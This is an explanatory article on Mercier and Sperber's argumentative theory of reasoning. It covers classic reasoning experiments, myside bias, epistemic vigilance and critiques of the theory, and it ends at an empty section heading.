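# The argumentative theory of reasoning and why facts often fail to change minds

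## What puzzle is the theory meant to solve?

The argumentative theory of reasoning is a hypothesis in cognitive psychology about why humans can reason. Its proponents, the cognitive scientists Hugo Mercier and Dan Sperber, think the ability evolved mainly so that people could produce arguments to convince others and evaluate the arguments others make. Sperber proposed the idea in papers published in 2000 and 2001, then developed it with Mercier, his former student. The standard statement of the theory is their 2011 article *Why do humans reason?* in the journal Behavioral and Brain Sciences.

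Most psychologists have assumed that people reason in order to reach truer beliefs and better decisions, but a large body of their own results doesn't fit this assumption. Since the 1960s, experiments have shown educated adults failing at logical problems a few lines long. Other experiments have shown that people who think about a question on which they already have an opinion mostly come up with reasons to support it. Neither result is what one would expect if reasoning exists to improve beliefs. Psychologists responded by revising their account of how reasoning works, but Mercier and Sperber complain that hardly anyone reconsidered what it is for.

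### Inference, reasoning and the classical view

The theory depends on a narrow definition of "reasoning" as finding and weighing reasons for a conclusion, with awareness of those reasons. Inference is any process that produces a new belief or other mental representation from earlier ones, usually without awareness of how. In *The Argumentative Theory*, a piece for the website Edge, Mercier (2011) gives the example of a pedestrian who sees a car coming and stays on the kerb. This pedestrian makes an inference without thinking about reasons. A pedestrian who thought "the car is close and moving fast, so I had better wait" would be reasoning, because they would be aware of their grounds for waiting. People rarely reason in this way and rely on inference for nearly everything they do in a day.

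The classical view is that reasoning exists mainly to improve the beliefs and decisions of the person who reasons. Mercier and Sperber trace this view to Descartes and the ancient Greeks. *Reasoning and Argumentation*, an encyclopedia article by Mercier (2025), dates it to the modern era. Aristotle described deduction as a kind of discourse, and according to the article, Western thinkers treated reasoning and arguing as much the same thing until a tradition following Descartes came to treat reasoning as a private act.

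In today's psychology, the classical view usually takes the form of a dual-process theory, which divides thinking into two kinds. System 1 is fast, effortless and unconscious, and its answers are mostly good but sometimes wrong in systematic ways. System 2, which is reasoning proper, is slow and conscious and relies heavily on working memory, the small store of information a person can keep in mind at once. On this view, the function of System 2 is to catch and fix System 1's mistakes. Dual-process theorists can accept that System 2 also makes mistakes. *Metareasoning*, a paper on how people monitor their own thinking, describes it as less prone to bias than System 1 but still open to error when someone applies the wrong analysis.

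Some defenders of the classical view argue instead that reasoning helps people cope with novelty and anticipate the future. Mercier and Sperber reply that this describes learning, which many animals do without reasoning. They accept that reasoning sometimes corrects an intuition, but ask whether it does so often enough to explain why humans have such a demanding ability, and why that ability has its particular weaknesses.

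### Three problems

Psychologists have repeatedly used three short problems to study those weaknesses. In the first, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. How much does the ball cost?

When told that a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and that the bat costs $1.00 more than the ball, most people give the first answer that comes to mind, which is that the ball costs 10 cents. But then the bat would cost $1.10 and the pair $1.20. If the ball costs x, the bat costs x + 1.00, so 2x + 1.00 = 1.10 and x is 5 cents. Almost any adult can do this arithmetic, which makes the error interesting. Frederick reported in *Cognitive Reflection and Decision Making* (2005) that people who answered 10 cents guessed that 92% of others would solve the problem, while people who answered 5 cents guessed 62%. He suggested that the second group had also thought of 10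 cents, rejected it, and realised that not everyone would do the same.

Dual-process theorists can naturally explain the wrong answer of 10 cents to the bat-and-ball problem by saying that System 1 supplies it and System 2 fails to check it. If so, warning people that many get the problem wrong should prompt them to check. The warning does help some people, but most still answer wrongly, so either it fails to prompt a check or the check is not good enough.

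The second problem is the selection task, which the psychologist Peter Wason devised in the 1960s. Participants see four cards, each with a letter on one side and a number on the other. The visible sides show E, K, 4 and 7. Participants must say which cards they need to turn over to find out whether the following rule is true: if a card has a vowel on one side, it has an even number on the other.

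The right choice is E and 7. An odd number behind the E would break the rule, and so would a vowel behind the 7. The K does not matter because the rule is only about vowels. The 4 does not matter either, because a consonant behind it would not break the rule. About 10% of people working alone get this right, according to the reviews Mercier and Sperber rely on. People usually choose the E alone, or the E and the 4.

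Subject matter makes a large difference. Ragni, Kola and Johnson-Laird (2017), in *The Wason Selection Task*, pooled 228 experiments and sorted them by the kind of rule. Participants chose correctly 19% of the time with abstract rules like the one about vowels, 29% with everyday rules, such as those about destinations and means of transport, and 64% with rules about what is permitted, such as a minimum age for drinking beer. (These percentages exclude everyone who made an unusual selection, so the 19% does not conflict with the 10% above.) When asked to look for under-age drinkers, most people see that they should check the beer drinker and the person who is too young. Why people who can look for violations here do not do so with letters and numbers is still in dispute. Ragni and colleagues counted at least 15 theories of the task, a number they found embarrassing for their field.

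In the 1970s, the psychologist Jonathan Evans tried a small change to the rule. If the rule is that a card with a vowel on one side does *not* have an even number on the other, people still pick the E and the 4, and now they are right. They seem to pick the cards that the rule mentions, whether or not those cards could prove it wrong. Mercier and Sperber conclude that this first choice comes from intuition and is not biased towards confirming anything. The trouble comes afterwards, when participants use reasoning to justify the cards they have already picked rather than to check whether they picked well.

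The third problem is older. For *On the failure to eliminate hypotheses in a conceptual task*, Wason (1960) told 29 psychology undergraduates that the numbers 2, 4, 6 followed a simple rule he had in mind. To discover the rule, they could write down other sets of three numbers, with their reasons for choosing them, and after each set he told them whether it followed the rule. He asked them to announce the rule only when they felt highly confident.

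The rule was any three numbers in increasing order. Six students got it right with their first announcement. Thirteen announced one wrong rule, nine announced two or more, and one never announced any. One 19-year-old's record is typical. She tried 1, 3, 5, then 16, 18, 20, then 99, 101, 103, was told each time that the numbers fit the rule, and announced that the rule was adding two. When told this was wrong, she proposed that the middle number is the average of the outer ones, then proposed an equivalent rule in different words, and gave up after 45 minutes. The six successful students tried an average of eight sets before announcing a rule, while those whose first announcement was wrong tried fewer than four. The successful students were also much more likely to try numbers that did not fit their current guess.

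### When testing the positive case makes sense

Wason took his result as evidence that intelligent adults rarely try to refute their own ideas, and for years psychologists cited it as a textbook case of confirmation bias. Klayman and Ha (1987), in *Confirmation, Disconfirmation, and Information in Hypothesis Testing*, showed that this conclusion was premature. The students had followed a positive test strategy, which means they tested numbers that they expected to fit the rule. Such a test can still refute a guess, because the numbers may turn out not to fit. Someone who believes that numbers must go up by two, and tries 1, 3, 5, will learn at once that the guess is wrong if the real rule is "three even numbers".

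Whether positive tests can expose an error depends on how the guess relates to the truth. Klayman and Ha imagine a manufacturer who believes that television commercials are the way to sell a product. If any visual medium would work, every commercial will succeed, and the manufacturer will never learn from running them that the belief is too narrow. If only prime-time commercials work, trying other media will produce only the expected failures, and the manufacturer can discover that the belief is too broad only by running more commercials. Wason designed his task to resemble the first case. Every set of numbers that goes up by two is also in increasing order, so a student who guessed "goes up by two" could test such sets forever and always hear "yes".

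Outside the laboratory, nobody knows in advance which situation they are in, but Klayman and Ha worked out which test is more likely to refute a hypothesis. Suppose a share p of all cases has the property of interest, and the hypothesis picks out about the same share. Then the chance that a positive test refutes the hypothesis, divided by the chance that a negative test does, is (1 − p)/p. The positive test is therefore more likely to refute the hypothesis when the property occurs in fewer than half of cases.

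In a made-up example, 100 of 1,000 people will develop a disease. A doctor's hypothesis picks out 100 people as at risk and is right about 60 of them, so checking someone in the at-risk group has a 40% chance of revealing a mistake. The other 40 patients are among the 900 people the doctor thought safe, so checking one of those has a chance of about 4.4%. The first chance is nine times the second, which matches the ratio of people who stay healthy to people who get the disease (0.9/0.1). Since most things that people want to predict or explain are fairly rare, testing positive cases is often the quickest way to be proved wrong. Wason's rule is also fairly rare, as only one in six random sets of three different numbers is in increasing order. But the calculation fails there because "going up by two" picks out a far smaller share of sets than the rule does.

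How the task is presented also affects how well people do. Klayman and Ha describe a version by Ryan Tweney and colleagues in which the experimenter said "DAX" for sets that fit the rule and "MED" for all others, instead of "yes" or "no". Participants now had two rules to find, and they tested each of them positively. They used even fewer negative tests than usual but solved the problem much more often.

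Mercier and Sperber accept this analysis. They compare the students to someone who looks for lost keys in the pocket where the keys ought to be, which is sensible and hardly a bias. But they find it telling that reasoning does so little to repair the strategy when it fails. Even when explicitly told to try to falsify their own hypotheses, fewer than one participant in ten managed it. The 2-4-6 task is therefore weak evidence that people are biased, but better evidence that reasoning fails to correct mistaken intuitions, which the classical view considers its main function.

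### Reasons for one's own side

Evidence of real bias comes from cases where people do reason, but one-sidedly. Myside bias is the tendency to find reasons for one's own view and against opposing views. It is more commonly called confirmation bias, but that name also covers the positive testing just described, which should be kept separate. In Mercier's example, a person who has quarrelled with a partner goes off to brood, thinks hard for an hour, and finds many reasons why the partner was at fault and none in the partner's defence. According to the research that Mercier and Sperber review, everyone seems to show the bias to some degree, whatever their general intelligence or open-mindedness.

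A related idea is motivated reasoning, in which the wish to reach or defend a particular conclusion steers a person's reasoning. Gamblers who have lost a bet, for instance, pick out events in the game to explain why they should have won. This differs from wishful thinking because the gamblers do not deny that they lost. They look for reasons, and the reasons they find all support the conclusion that they should have won.

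Defenders of the classical view explain at least part of this by arguing that reasoning is hard work and working memory is small, so people settle for the first answer that seems good enough and do not search for counterexamples. This is plausible for the bat and ball but less convincing for the quarrel, because limited mental resources should make people reason badly in every direction, and psychologists find that people favour their own side. Mercier and Sperber add that people are good at finding flaws in claims they disagree with, though this is no easier than finding flaws in their own. They argue that we should expect this bias if reasoning is for convincing others, since a person making a case has little use for opposing arguments. They also note that people who do badly on the selection task alone do far better when they can argue about it in a group.

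### How the theory became known

The 2011 article drew attention well beyond psychology within a year of publication. The moral psychologist Jonathan Haidt had told an Edge seminar in July 2010 that all psychology departments should post its abstract on their walls. Steven Pinker praised it, and journalists at Newsweek and Wired wrote about it. In 2017 Mercier and Sperber published a book, *The Enigma of Reason*, and that February the New Yorker ran Elizabeth Kolbert's essay *Why Facts Don’t Change Our Minds*, which brought the theory to a general readership.

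Haidt's summary of the theory, "Reasoning was designed by evolution to help us win arguments," leaves out part of it. Mercier's own wording, on the same web page, is that people reason both to convince others *and* to evaluate what others tell them. Omitting evaluation makes it easy to move from the theory to the claim in Kolbert's title, and many people now treat the two as one idea.

The argumentative theory and the claim that facts don't change minds are separate. The theory is about why the capacity to reason evolved and persisted, while the claim is about what happens when a person meets evidence against a belief. Mercier and Sperber assert the first and reject the second as a general rule. They do describe experiments in which people with settled views read opposing arguments and came away more convinced than before, so the popular version has some basis. But they also argue that a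 group can get good results from members who each push their own solution, as long as good arguments can sway people, and they judge that they generally can. Their theory depends on this, because if listeners never changed their minds, speakers would gain nothing by offering reasons, and it would be hard to see how a capacity for arguing could have evolved. The claim in Kolbert's title could also be right even if the theory is wrong. People might ignore a fact because they distrust whoever reports it, or because they have seen stronger evidence on the other side, and neither would be evidence of what reasoning is for.

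## What does the theory say reasoning is, and how does it work?

The argumentative theory covers what reasoning is as well as what it is for. Mercier and Sperber think reasoning is one of the many mechanisms people have for making intuitive inferences, specifically the one that deals with reasons. They reject the dual-process view that reasoning is a separate system that corrects intuition.

### Intuitions about reasons

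Humans and other animals constantly work out how far away something is, how hard they must pull to lift it, whether they can eat it, and whether it is about to attack them. In *Précis of The Enigma of Reason*, a summary of their 2017 book, Mercier and Sperber (2019) argue that each kind of problem has its own mechanism, part instinct and part learning, rather than one general-purpose ability handling them all. Most of these mechanisms work without anyone noticing. Sometimes people become aware of the result but not of the process that produced it. They then have an intuition, a conclusion that comes with a feeling of confidence and no explanation, as when a diner glances at a dish on another table and feels sure of liking it.

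Mercier and Sperber call a belief intuitive if the person who holds it is not aware of any reasons for it, and reflective if the person is aware of some. The reason for a reflective belief may be trust in a doctor or a priest, or that the belief follows from other things the person accepts. Reasoning produces reflective beliefs, but it is less different from intuition than it looks, because people are aware of their reasons but not of how they came to judge them good.

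The 2011 article illustrates this with Descartes's argument "I think, therefore I am". Most people believe that they exist and have never looked for a reason. If they did look, they would probably find Descartes's argument convincing, because it seems plainly inconsistent to say "I think" and deny "I am". It is much harder to say why the argument is good, and philosophers still disagree about it. So a person can hold the belief reflectively, with a reason in mind, and still rely on intuition, as the diner does, to see that the reason supports the belief.

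An inference is a process, while an argument is a representation made up of premises, a conclusion and some indication of how they connect. The diner made an inference without any argument. Mercier and Sperber propose a mechanism that makes inferences *about* arguments, producing an intuition about how well a premise supports a conclusion. It is one of a few human mechanisms that deal with representations, including one for working out what other people believe and another for working out what speakers mean.

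Reasoning proper is the conscious use of these intuitions. People accept a conclusion because the argument for it seems strong, join steps that each seem right into a longer argument, or present the argument to someone else. They do these things deliberately, but every step depends on a judgement whose workings they cannot observe.

Mercier and Sperber argue that reasoning is a narrow mechanism that deals only with arguments. Because arguments can be about anything, people can still reason about rent, theology and prime numbers. Mercier and Sperber call this "virtual domain generality". In *Some Clarifications About the Argumentative Theory of Reasoning*, Mercier (2012) suggests that people judge arguments using intuitions they already have. For example, they know intuitively not to drink milk that smells bad, and they use the same intuition to judge the argument "You shouldn't drink this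 milk because it smells bad". When someone appeals to an expert, listeners draw on their ordinary sense of whom to trust. Mercier admits that these links between kinds of argument and kinds of intuition are still speculative.

On this account, reasoning is not the same as System 2. Someone looking for a friend in a crowd uses face recognition, a typical System 1 mechanism, slowly and with effort. And people who are arguing often find and judge reasons quickly, with no sense of effort.

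### Is reason a module?

Mercier and Sperber call their proposed mechanism for reasoning a module, and several sympathetic reviewers of their book objected to the word. Chater and Oaksford (2018), in *The enigma is not entirely dispelled*, agree that reasoning is a type of intuition rather than a separate system, but ask in what sense, if any, it is a module. Dutilh Novaes (2018), in *The enduring enigma of reason*, disputes the modular view and parts of the evolutionary account.

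Part of the trouble is that "module" has two meanings. The philosopher Jerry Fodor, who popularized the term in the 1980s, reserved it for low-level systems, such as those for perception and language, that work automatically and are little affected by what else a person knows. This is why a visual illusion persists even after the viewer has learned that it is one. Judging an argument seems to be the opposite, because anything a person knows might be relevant. Biologists use the word more loosely. Sperber (2001), in *In defense of massive modularity*, describes the liver, the eyes and the muscles as modular parts of the body that nobody finds controversial.

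In *Why a modular approach to reason?*, their reply to the reviewers, Mercier and Sperber say that objections to Fodor's kind of module do not count against theirs. They say their module judges reasons by metacognitive properties, such as the confidence that accompanies an intuition. This may explain how one mechanism could judge arguments about both milk and prime numbers without knowing about either.

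The looser meaning makes the claim easier to defend but less informative, because it then amounts to little more than saying that reasoning is a specialised ability with its own function. It is still unclear whether a single mechanism carries out that function. If the intuition about bad milk determines whether the argument about bad milk is any good, it is not obvious how much is left for a module of reasons to do. But the claim about function does not depend on there being a single mechanism. Mercier and Sperber noted in 2011 that they were testing it without assuming any particular mechanism, and Sterelny (2018), in *Why reason?*, accepts most of their evolutionary case while doubting their modular psychology.

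### What the account leaves out

A different objection is that the theory covers less of human thinking than Mercier and Sperber imply. Mascarenhas (2019), in *Review of Mercier and Sperber's The Enigma of Reason*, distinguishes first-order inferences, which are about the world, from higher-order inferences, which are about reasons. He finds the theory persuasive for higher-order inferences but argues that many psychologists of "reasoning" have been studying first-order ones. In the bat-and-ball problem, for example, the answer "ten cents" comes to mind before anyone has started looking for reasons.

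Mascarenhas's other example is the conjunction fallacy, which Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described in 1983. After reading a description of a politically active young woman, about 85% of participants judged it more probable that she was a bank teller and a feminist than that she was a bank teller. This cannot be right, because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. Tversky and Kahneman proposed that people unconsciously answer an easier question, about how typical the woman seems. Their explanation does not involve reasons, so the argumentative theory does not compete with it. For inferences like these, Mascarenhas thinks the old idea that they help people find the truth and make good decisions is still perfectly plausible. He also doubts that discussing the bat-and-ball problem with friends silences the voice, even if it leads people to the right answer.

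In *Replies to Critics*, Mercier and Sperber (2019) accept that their thesis applies only to reason as they define it, and say they were targeting only the classical view of System 2. Because this definition is narrow, the theory can explain why people who think about their answer to the bat-and-ball problem so rarely change it, but not why 10 cents comes to mind first.

The psychologist Ira Noveck, another reviewer, asked Mercier and Sperber to defend their low estimate of the role of logic. They reply that people make deductions all the time, probably more often than psychologists realise. Anyone who hears that Ira is in Paris or in London, and that he is not in London, sees at once that he must be in Paris. But seeing what follows from a statement is different from coming to believe it. A listener who is sure that Ira is not in Paris will make the same deduction and infer that the speaker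 is wrong. Mercier and Sperber therefore think that deduction matters mainly for understanding language. In arguments, they say, people use logical form as a rhetorical tool, which clarifies the link between premises and conclusion and often makes it look stronger than it is. Even with a mathematical proof, students must be able to grasp each step intuitively, and they learn from the proof how to combine those steps to reach the conclusion.

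### Reasons after the fact

Mercier and Sperber's 2011 article was about argument, and their 2017 book added that people also use reasons to justify themselves. Humans cooperate a great deal with people who are not their relatives, so they need to know who is competent and fair. They see only a little of how others behave and rely on gossip for the rest, which makes a good reputation valuable. People therefore have a motive to explain their conduct in a favourable light, and everyone else has a motive to check the explanation. Mercier and Sperber call the theory interactionist because it now covers both argument and justification.

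People tend to justify their decisions after making them. Dogramaci (2020), in *What is the Function of Reasoning?*, quotes the view in Mercier and Sperber's book that the main role of reasons is "to explain and justify after the fact the conclusions we have reached". He describes these as advertised reasons, which people present as good but which may not be good and may have had nothing to do with what the person believed or did. Mercier and Sperber assume that the reason a participant gives for an answer in an experiment probably played no part in producing it, and they consider this normal. The participant could use the same reason to persuade somebody else, which is why the theory assigns justification and argument to a single ability.

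People can believe something because of a reason, as they are supposed to with reflective beliefs, even if reasons mostly come after people have made up their minds. A speaker usually already holds a view before finding a reason for it, but the same reason can persuade a listener who is undecided or disagrees.

### What speakers and listeners need

Most of the theory's predictions come from this difference between speakers and listeners. In a 2016 review article, Mercier explains them with the example of a couple, Sarah and Martin, who are choosing between two flats. Sarah prefers the one in Soho. She is unlikely to give way if Martin just says they should take the one in Brooklyn, so he argues that its rent is lower and his commute would be shorter. She answers that her commute would be longer and that the Soho flat is bigger.

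The theory predicts that people will be biased when they produce arguments, because arguments for the other side don't help them persuade. For example, if Martin is trying to persuade Sarah to favor Brooklyn over Soho, listing Soho's attractions won't help him.

The theory also predicts that people will be lazy about the quality of their arguments. Martin's point about his commute is weak as it stands, because Sarah can reply that hers would get longer. He could have answered this in advance by saying that he goes to work every weekday and she goes only twice a week. But Sarah might have objected instead that she has had the longer commute for years, that she would have to travel at rush hour, or that the new route goes through unpleasant parts of the city. Preparing for every objection would be a lot of work, most of it wasted. It is easier for Martin to offer the first passable reason and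 let Sarah tell him what is wrong with it.

As a listener, Sarah would often end up worse off if any argument could sway her, but if none could, she would miss things that Martin knows and she does not. Mercier gives the example of a subway journey. Sarah plans to take line A, and Martin tells her to take line B. She may ignore this advice on its own, but she will probably change her plans if he adds that line A wasn't working this morning. The theory therefore predicts that people will be demanding when they evaluate other people's arguments, but fair enough to recognise a good argument for a conclusion they dislike.

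Critics have questioned whether one-sided arguments persuade best. In a commentary printed with the 2011 article, the psychologist Christopher Wolfe describes experiments in which he and his colleagues asked people to write argumentative essays. The writers were as one-sided when defending a position they disagreed with as when defending their own. This fits the theory quite well, because it connects the bias with making a case. But in other experiments, readers agreed more with essays that raised and rebutted opposing points than with essays that left them out, and rated them as better.

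Mercier and Sperber can reply that essay writers have nobody present to raise objections, so a habit that works in conversation works badly in writing. This is reasonable, but it means that people fail to adjust when they know nobody will answer. Dogramaci raises a more basic problem about the evolutionary case, asking what speakers gain by spreading their beliefs, which may be false.

### Conflict and dialogue

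If people are fairer as listeners than as speakers, reasoning should work best when they spend much of their time judging other people's arguments. Mercier expects this to depend on how much dialogue there is and how much conflict between views. His table of outcomes, slightly condensed, looks like this:

| | Little or no conflict | Conflict |
|---|---|---|
| **Reasoning alone** | A person with a strong opinion finds arguments for it and accepts them even if they are weak. | A person with conflicting intuitions finds arguments for each, and the one with the most available arguments wins. |
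| **Receiving an argument without dialogue** | An inconclusive argument meets a strong opinion. The person thinks of counterarguments, and the argument has no effect or backfires. | A strong argument meets a strong opinion, or a decent argument meets a weak one. The person moves towards the argument's conclusion. |
| **Dialogue** | People who agree pile up arguments without examining them well, and may become more extreme. | People who disagree produce and evaluate arguments, and the best-defended opinion, usually the best available, gains influence. |

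Evaluation outweighs production in only two of these six cases: when someone encounters an argument strong enough to make them doubt their view, and when people who disagree talk to each other.

People who reason alone with conflicting intuitions often choose whatever they can most easily justify. In an experiment by Itamar Simonson, which the 2011 article describes, participants chose between a cheaper beer and a better one, and some chose each. When Simonson offered some participants a third beer, which cost more than the better one but was not of higher quality, more people chose the better beer. They had learned nothing new about it, but they could now argue that it was as good as the third beer and cost less. The effect was stronger when people had to justify their choice.

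A gambling experiment by Tversky and Eldar Shafir shows something similar. Participants imagined that they had just played a game with an equal chance of winning $200 or losing $100, and could play again. Most accepted if they knew they had won, and most accepted if they knew they had lost, but most refused if they did not know the result. Mercier and Sperber argue that winners can tell themselves they can afford to lose, and losers can hope to make up their loss, but people who do not know the result cannot use either reason.

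Arguments without dialogue matter for the claim that facts don't change minds. Mercier imagines Sarah and Martin discussing the flats by text message. Martin says his commute would be shorter. Sarah accepts this as a point for Brooklyn, but it isn't enough to change her mind, and she sends back several objections. If Martin can't get to his phone to answer them, she may end up more convinced than before that she is right, even though she judged his argument fairly. Newspaper readers and many participants in experiments are in Sarah's position, because they can think of objections but nobody is there to answer them.

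The table risks being circular. If an argument counts as inconclusive whenever it fails to persuade, no failure of persuasion can be evidence against the table. Psychologists therefore need a measure of an argument's strength that does not depend on who accepts it. Mercier himself lists as an open question whether people's prior beliefs bias their evaluation of an argument at the moment they read or hear it.

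Mercier says that dialogue, too, works only if the people involved share some incentives, even if only an interest in being right. In their 2011 article, Mercier and Sperber add that people defending an opinion don't really look for information in what their opponents say, and treat it from the start as something to rebut. Agreement doesn't always make a group more extreme, however. In *Replies to Critics*, Mercier and Sperber mention twelve Quakers who campaigned against slavery in Britain. All twelve wanted slavery to end, but they settled on ending the slave trade rather than demanding immediate emancipation, which was unrealistic at the time. Mercier and Sperber suggest that this was because the twelve disagreed about the best means and so still had something to argue about.

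### What would refute the theory?

Critics often complain that evolutionary explanations of behaviour can't be proved wrong, and Mercier and Sperber try to answer this by saying what would count against theirs. They claim that reasoning has certain features, and that these features fit its supposed function better than any other function. Either claim could be false. They say it would count against the theory if people were deeply biased against good arguments that challenge their views. If the myside bias affected all human thinking, not just reasoning, the theory would lose some support, because the bias would no longer need a special explanation.

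They also make some narrower predictions that are easier to check. People should be more likely to choose an option because it is easy to justify when they have to answer for the choice, and less likely when another task is keeping their minds busy. Animals should not make the mistakes that people make when choosing this way.

Not every failure of argument would count against the theory, however. Suppose a man buys a horse for $60, sells it for $70, buys it back for $80 and sells it for $90. He has made $20, but some people subtract $10 because he bought the horse back for $10 more than he had sold it for. Laura Macchi and Maria Bagassi found that people who made this mistake rejected the correct calculation unless the explanation dealt with the imaginary loss. Mercier and Sperber reply that people can have the right answer without being able to say why it is right, and that the theory allows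 for such exceptions. They concede that the exceptions would be a serious problem for the theory if they were more common than the cases in which argument works.

It is also hard to tell why a listener is unmoved by a good argument, since the cause could be distrust or stronger opposing evidence. Mercier (2012) adds that people sometimes reject a challenge without reasoning about it at all, to avoid looking inconsistent. All of these surely happen, but together they could explain away almost any refusal to change one's mind. A fair test has to measure what people think of the argument separately from whether they accept its conclusion.

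Mercier and Sperber admit at the end of their 2011 article that most of its predictions also follow from other theories. They claim that their theory does better at explaining *why* people have a myside bias or choose what they can justify, and at bringing many separate findings under one idea. This is a merit, but it is not the same as predicting something that the rival theories rule out. According to Mercier, good performance in groups cannot by itself separate his theory from the classical view, because the classical view does not imply that groups reason badly. He considers poor performance by people reasoning alone more telling, along with choices in which the option that is easiest to justify is not the best one. For such choices, the classical view predicts that reasoning will lead people to the better option, while the argumentative theory predicts that it will lead them to the one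 they can defend.

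## Why would evolution favour a capacity for argument?

Arguing takes time and effort, and a listener who falls for a bad argument may end up worse off than one who never listened. Anyone who thinks reasoning evolved for argument therefore has to explain how speakers and listeners each benefited.

In biology, the function of a trait is the effect that explains why the trait evolved and persisted. A trait can have several functions and suit one better than the others. Mercier and Sperber give the example of human feet, which people use to walk and run. People put the whole sole on the ground, which suits walking better, so walking is probably the main function of feet. People also play the trumpet with their mouths and tattoo their skin, but these uses are not functions because they do not explain why humans have mouths or skin. Mercier and Sperber accept that reasoning may have helped people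 in several ways, and claim only that it suits argument best.

### Why listeners need protection

Communication lasts only if it benefits both sides. Listeners benefit from learning true things they could not easily have found out alone. Speakers benefit from influencing what listeners do, and a lie can achieve this as well as the truth. If lies and mistakes harmed listeners more than true messages helped them, they would stop listening, and speakers would have no reason to talk.

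Some animal signals avoid this problem by being hard to produce. Only a strong stag can grow and carry large antlers, so the antlers are good evidence of strength. Most human speech is what economists call cheap talk, because a false sentence takes no more effort to say than a true one. Saying "there is water over that hill" doesn't show whether there is any, though a few sentences, such as "I am not mute", prove themselves when spoken.

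In 2010, Sperber, Mercier and several colleagues gave the name epistemic vigilance to the mental checks that protect listeners from false or dishonest information. Mercier and Sperber consider two of these checks the most important. Listeners adjust their trust in a speaker according to how competent and well-meaning the speaker seems, and they check whether a message is coherent with what they already believe. The second check starts as soon as they try to understand the message, because understanding it means relating it to what they know.

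When a message conflicts with what the listener believes, the simplest response is to reject it. This is safe, but the listener may lose a chance to correct a mistake. The listener can instead weigh the old belief against the speaker's reliability. If a friend with excellent judgement says something surprising, the listener must doubt either the friend's judgement or the old belief, and giving up the belief is often the smaller change.

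Both checks will sometimes block true and useful messages, especially from people the listener does not know well. A speaker may overcome this by mentioning her credentials, for instance that she is a doctor. If she has none, she can argue, starting from things the listener already accepts and showing that rejecting her claim would be less coherent than accepting it. Mercier and Sperber remark that few readers of their article would accept its conclusions on trust alone.

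On this account, speakers began to argue to get past listeners' checks. Listeners who could tell good arguments from bad ones then did better, which put pressure on speakers to argue better. Mercier and Sperber describe the result, at least in some cultures, as a kind of arms race. A dishonest speaker can still offer a bad argument and hope nobody notices, but offering it lets listeners inspect it.

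### An example with numbers

Suppose one hunter tells another that a herd has moved into the next valley. If the second hunter believes the message and it is true, he gains 2 units. If he believes it and it is false, he wastes the day and loses 8. If he ignores it, he neither gains nor loses anything. If his confidence that the message is true is p, believing it gains him 2p − 8(1 − p) on average, which is more than zero only if p is above 80%.

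The listener thinks there is a 60% chance that the speaker's message is true. If he believes it, he gains 2 units when it is true and loses 8 when it is false, so on average he loses 2 units (0.6 × 2 − 0.4 × 8 = −2). He sensibly ignores the message, but he misses the herd whenever the message is true.

Now the speaker points to fresh tracks and says that the herd must have made them on its way to the valley. Suppose that 90% of speakers whose claim is true can offer an argument like this, which the listener can check for himself, but only 15% of speakers whose claim is false can. The argument is then 6 times as probable if the claim is true as if it is false (0.9/0.15), a figure called the likelihood ratio. The listener's odds were 60 to 40, or 1.5 to 1. Multiplying by 6 makes them 9 to 1, so his confidence rises to 90% and he sets off for the valley.

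Of 100 messages from speakers like this one, 60 are true, and 54 of those come with an argument. The other 40 are false, and 6 of those come with an argument. A listener who believes only the 60 messages with arguments gains 54 × 2 − 6 × 8 = 60 units, while one who believes every message loses 200. Speakers who offer no argument now look less trustworthy than before, because only 6 of the remaining 40 messages are true. Once some people argue, others have to argue too if they want listeners to believe them.

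The benefit depends on the numbers. An argument of this strength will not persuade a listener whose trust in the speaker is below 40%. If speakers with false claims could produce a passable argument more than about a third of the time, the argument would not persuade the listener whose trust is 60% either. The listener also needs a rough idea of how often true and false claims come with such arguments, and must be able to check them with little effort. Checking an argument would not be worthwhile if it reduced the listener's payoff by more than 1 unit.

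The most demanding assumption is that the listener can check the argument. In an interview with Boyd (2018), *Evolution and the Enigma of Reason*, Mercier and Sperber said that people have to take testimony on trust but can examine a reason on its merits. This is true of tracks on the ground or a mathematical proof, but less so of many everyday arguments. When Martin told Sarah that line A wasn't working, she had only his word for it. His argument could still help if she found the premise easier to believe than the bare advice, perhaps because a lie about a closed line would be easy to expose.

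In their 2019 replies to critics, Mercier and Sperber describe an experiment in which people received equally strong arguments from sources they either trusted or distrusted. The source did not seem to affect how people judged the arguments. Mercier and Sperber call this result preliminary, but if it holds up, it supports the idea that arguments can persuade people even when trust is low.

### What does the speaker gain?

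The example does not explain why the first hunter wants the second to go to the valley. Dogramaci thinks this is a serious gap in the theory, because Mercier and Sperber explain the myside bias by its benefit to speakers. A speaker would obviously benefit from being able to make people believe whatever suits him, but the myside bias helps him spread what he already believes, which may be false or may not suit him.

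Dogramaci considers the possible cases in which a speaker and a listener disagree about tomorrow's weather. If they have the same evidence, the speaker is as likely as the listener to be the irrational one, so he gains nothing on average by winning. If he has extra evidence and knows it, he can share it without needing a bias towards his own view. If he doesn't know whose evidence is better, always pushing his own view will spread worse views as often as better ones.

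Mercier read a draft of this argument and replied that both people do best to start by assuming they are right, and to let listeners sort the true beliefs from the false. Dogramaci answers that nobody has shown this to be more efficient than making concessions as soon as someone disagrees.

In their book, Mercier and Sperber also defend bias in speakers as a way to divide up the work. They imagine two engineers, Ella and Dick, who both want to build a good bridge. Ella prefers a suspension bridge and Dick a cantilever. Each could research the pros and cons of both designs, but they would duplicate much of the work. If each makes the case for one design and judges the other's case, each has to find only half as many arguments. The saving depends on arguments being easier to judge than to find.

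Dogramaci accepts that this might apply to bridges. He also suggests that two mathematicians might discover more useful results if one spent her life trying to prove a conjecture and the other spent his trying to refute it. But he thinks the reasons for and against most everyday choices are not hard to find, and that when people miss them, it is usually because of myside bias.

Part of the answer is that people often argue about what to do. Mercier and Sperber said in 2011 that communicators argue for whatever they benefit from having their audience believe. Sarah benefits from winning the argument about the flats because she wants to live in Soho. Factual beliefs can matter in the same way. If a hunter thinks the herd is in the valley but cannot hunt it alone, he needs his companions to think so too. This answer works less well when the speaker has nothing at stake, as when friends argue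 about who won a match twenty years ago.

In 2020 the philosopher Uwe Peters proposed that confirmation bias has a different benefit, which is that it helps people bring others, and social arrangements more widely, into line with their beliefs about them. For example, parents who are convinced that their daughter is musical may notice every sign of talent, praise her and pay for lessons, until she really is musical. This could explain bias in beliefs about people, who can change to match what others expect of them, but it poorly explains bias in beliefs about things that expectations can't change, such as the weather. It also doesn't require anyone to argue, so it explains the bias more than it explains reasoning.

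### Children and small-scale societies

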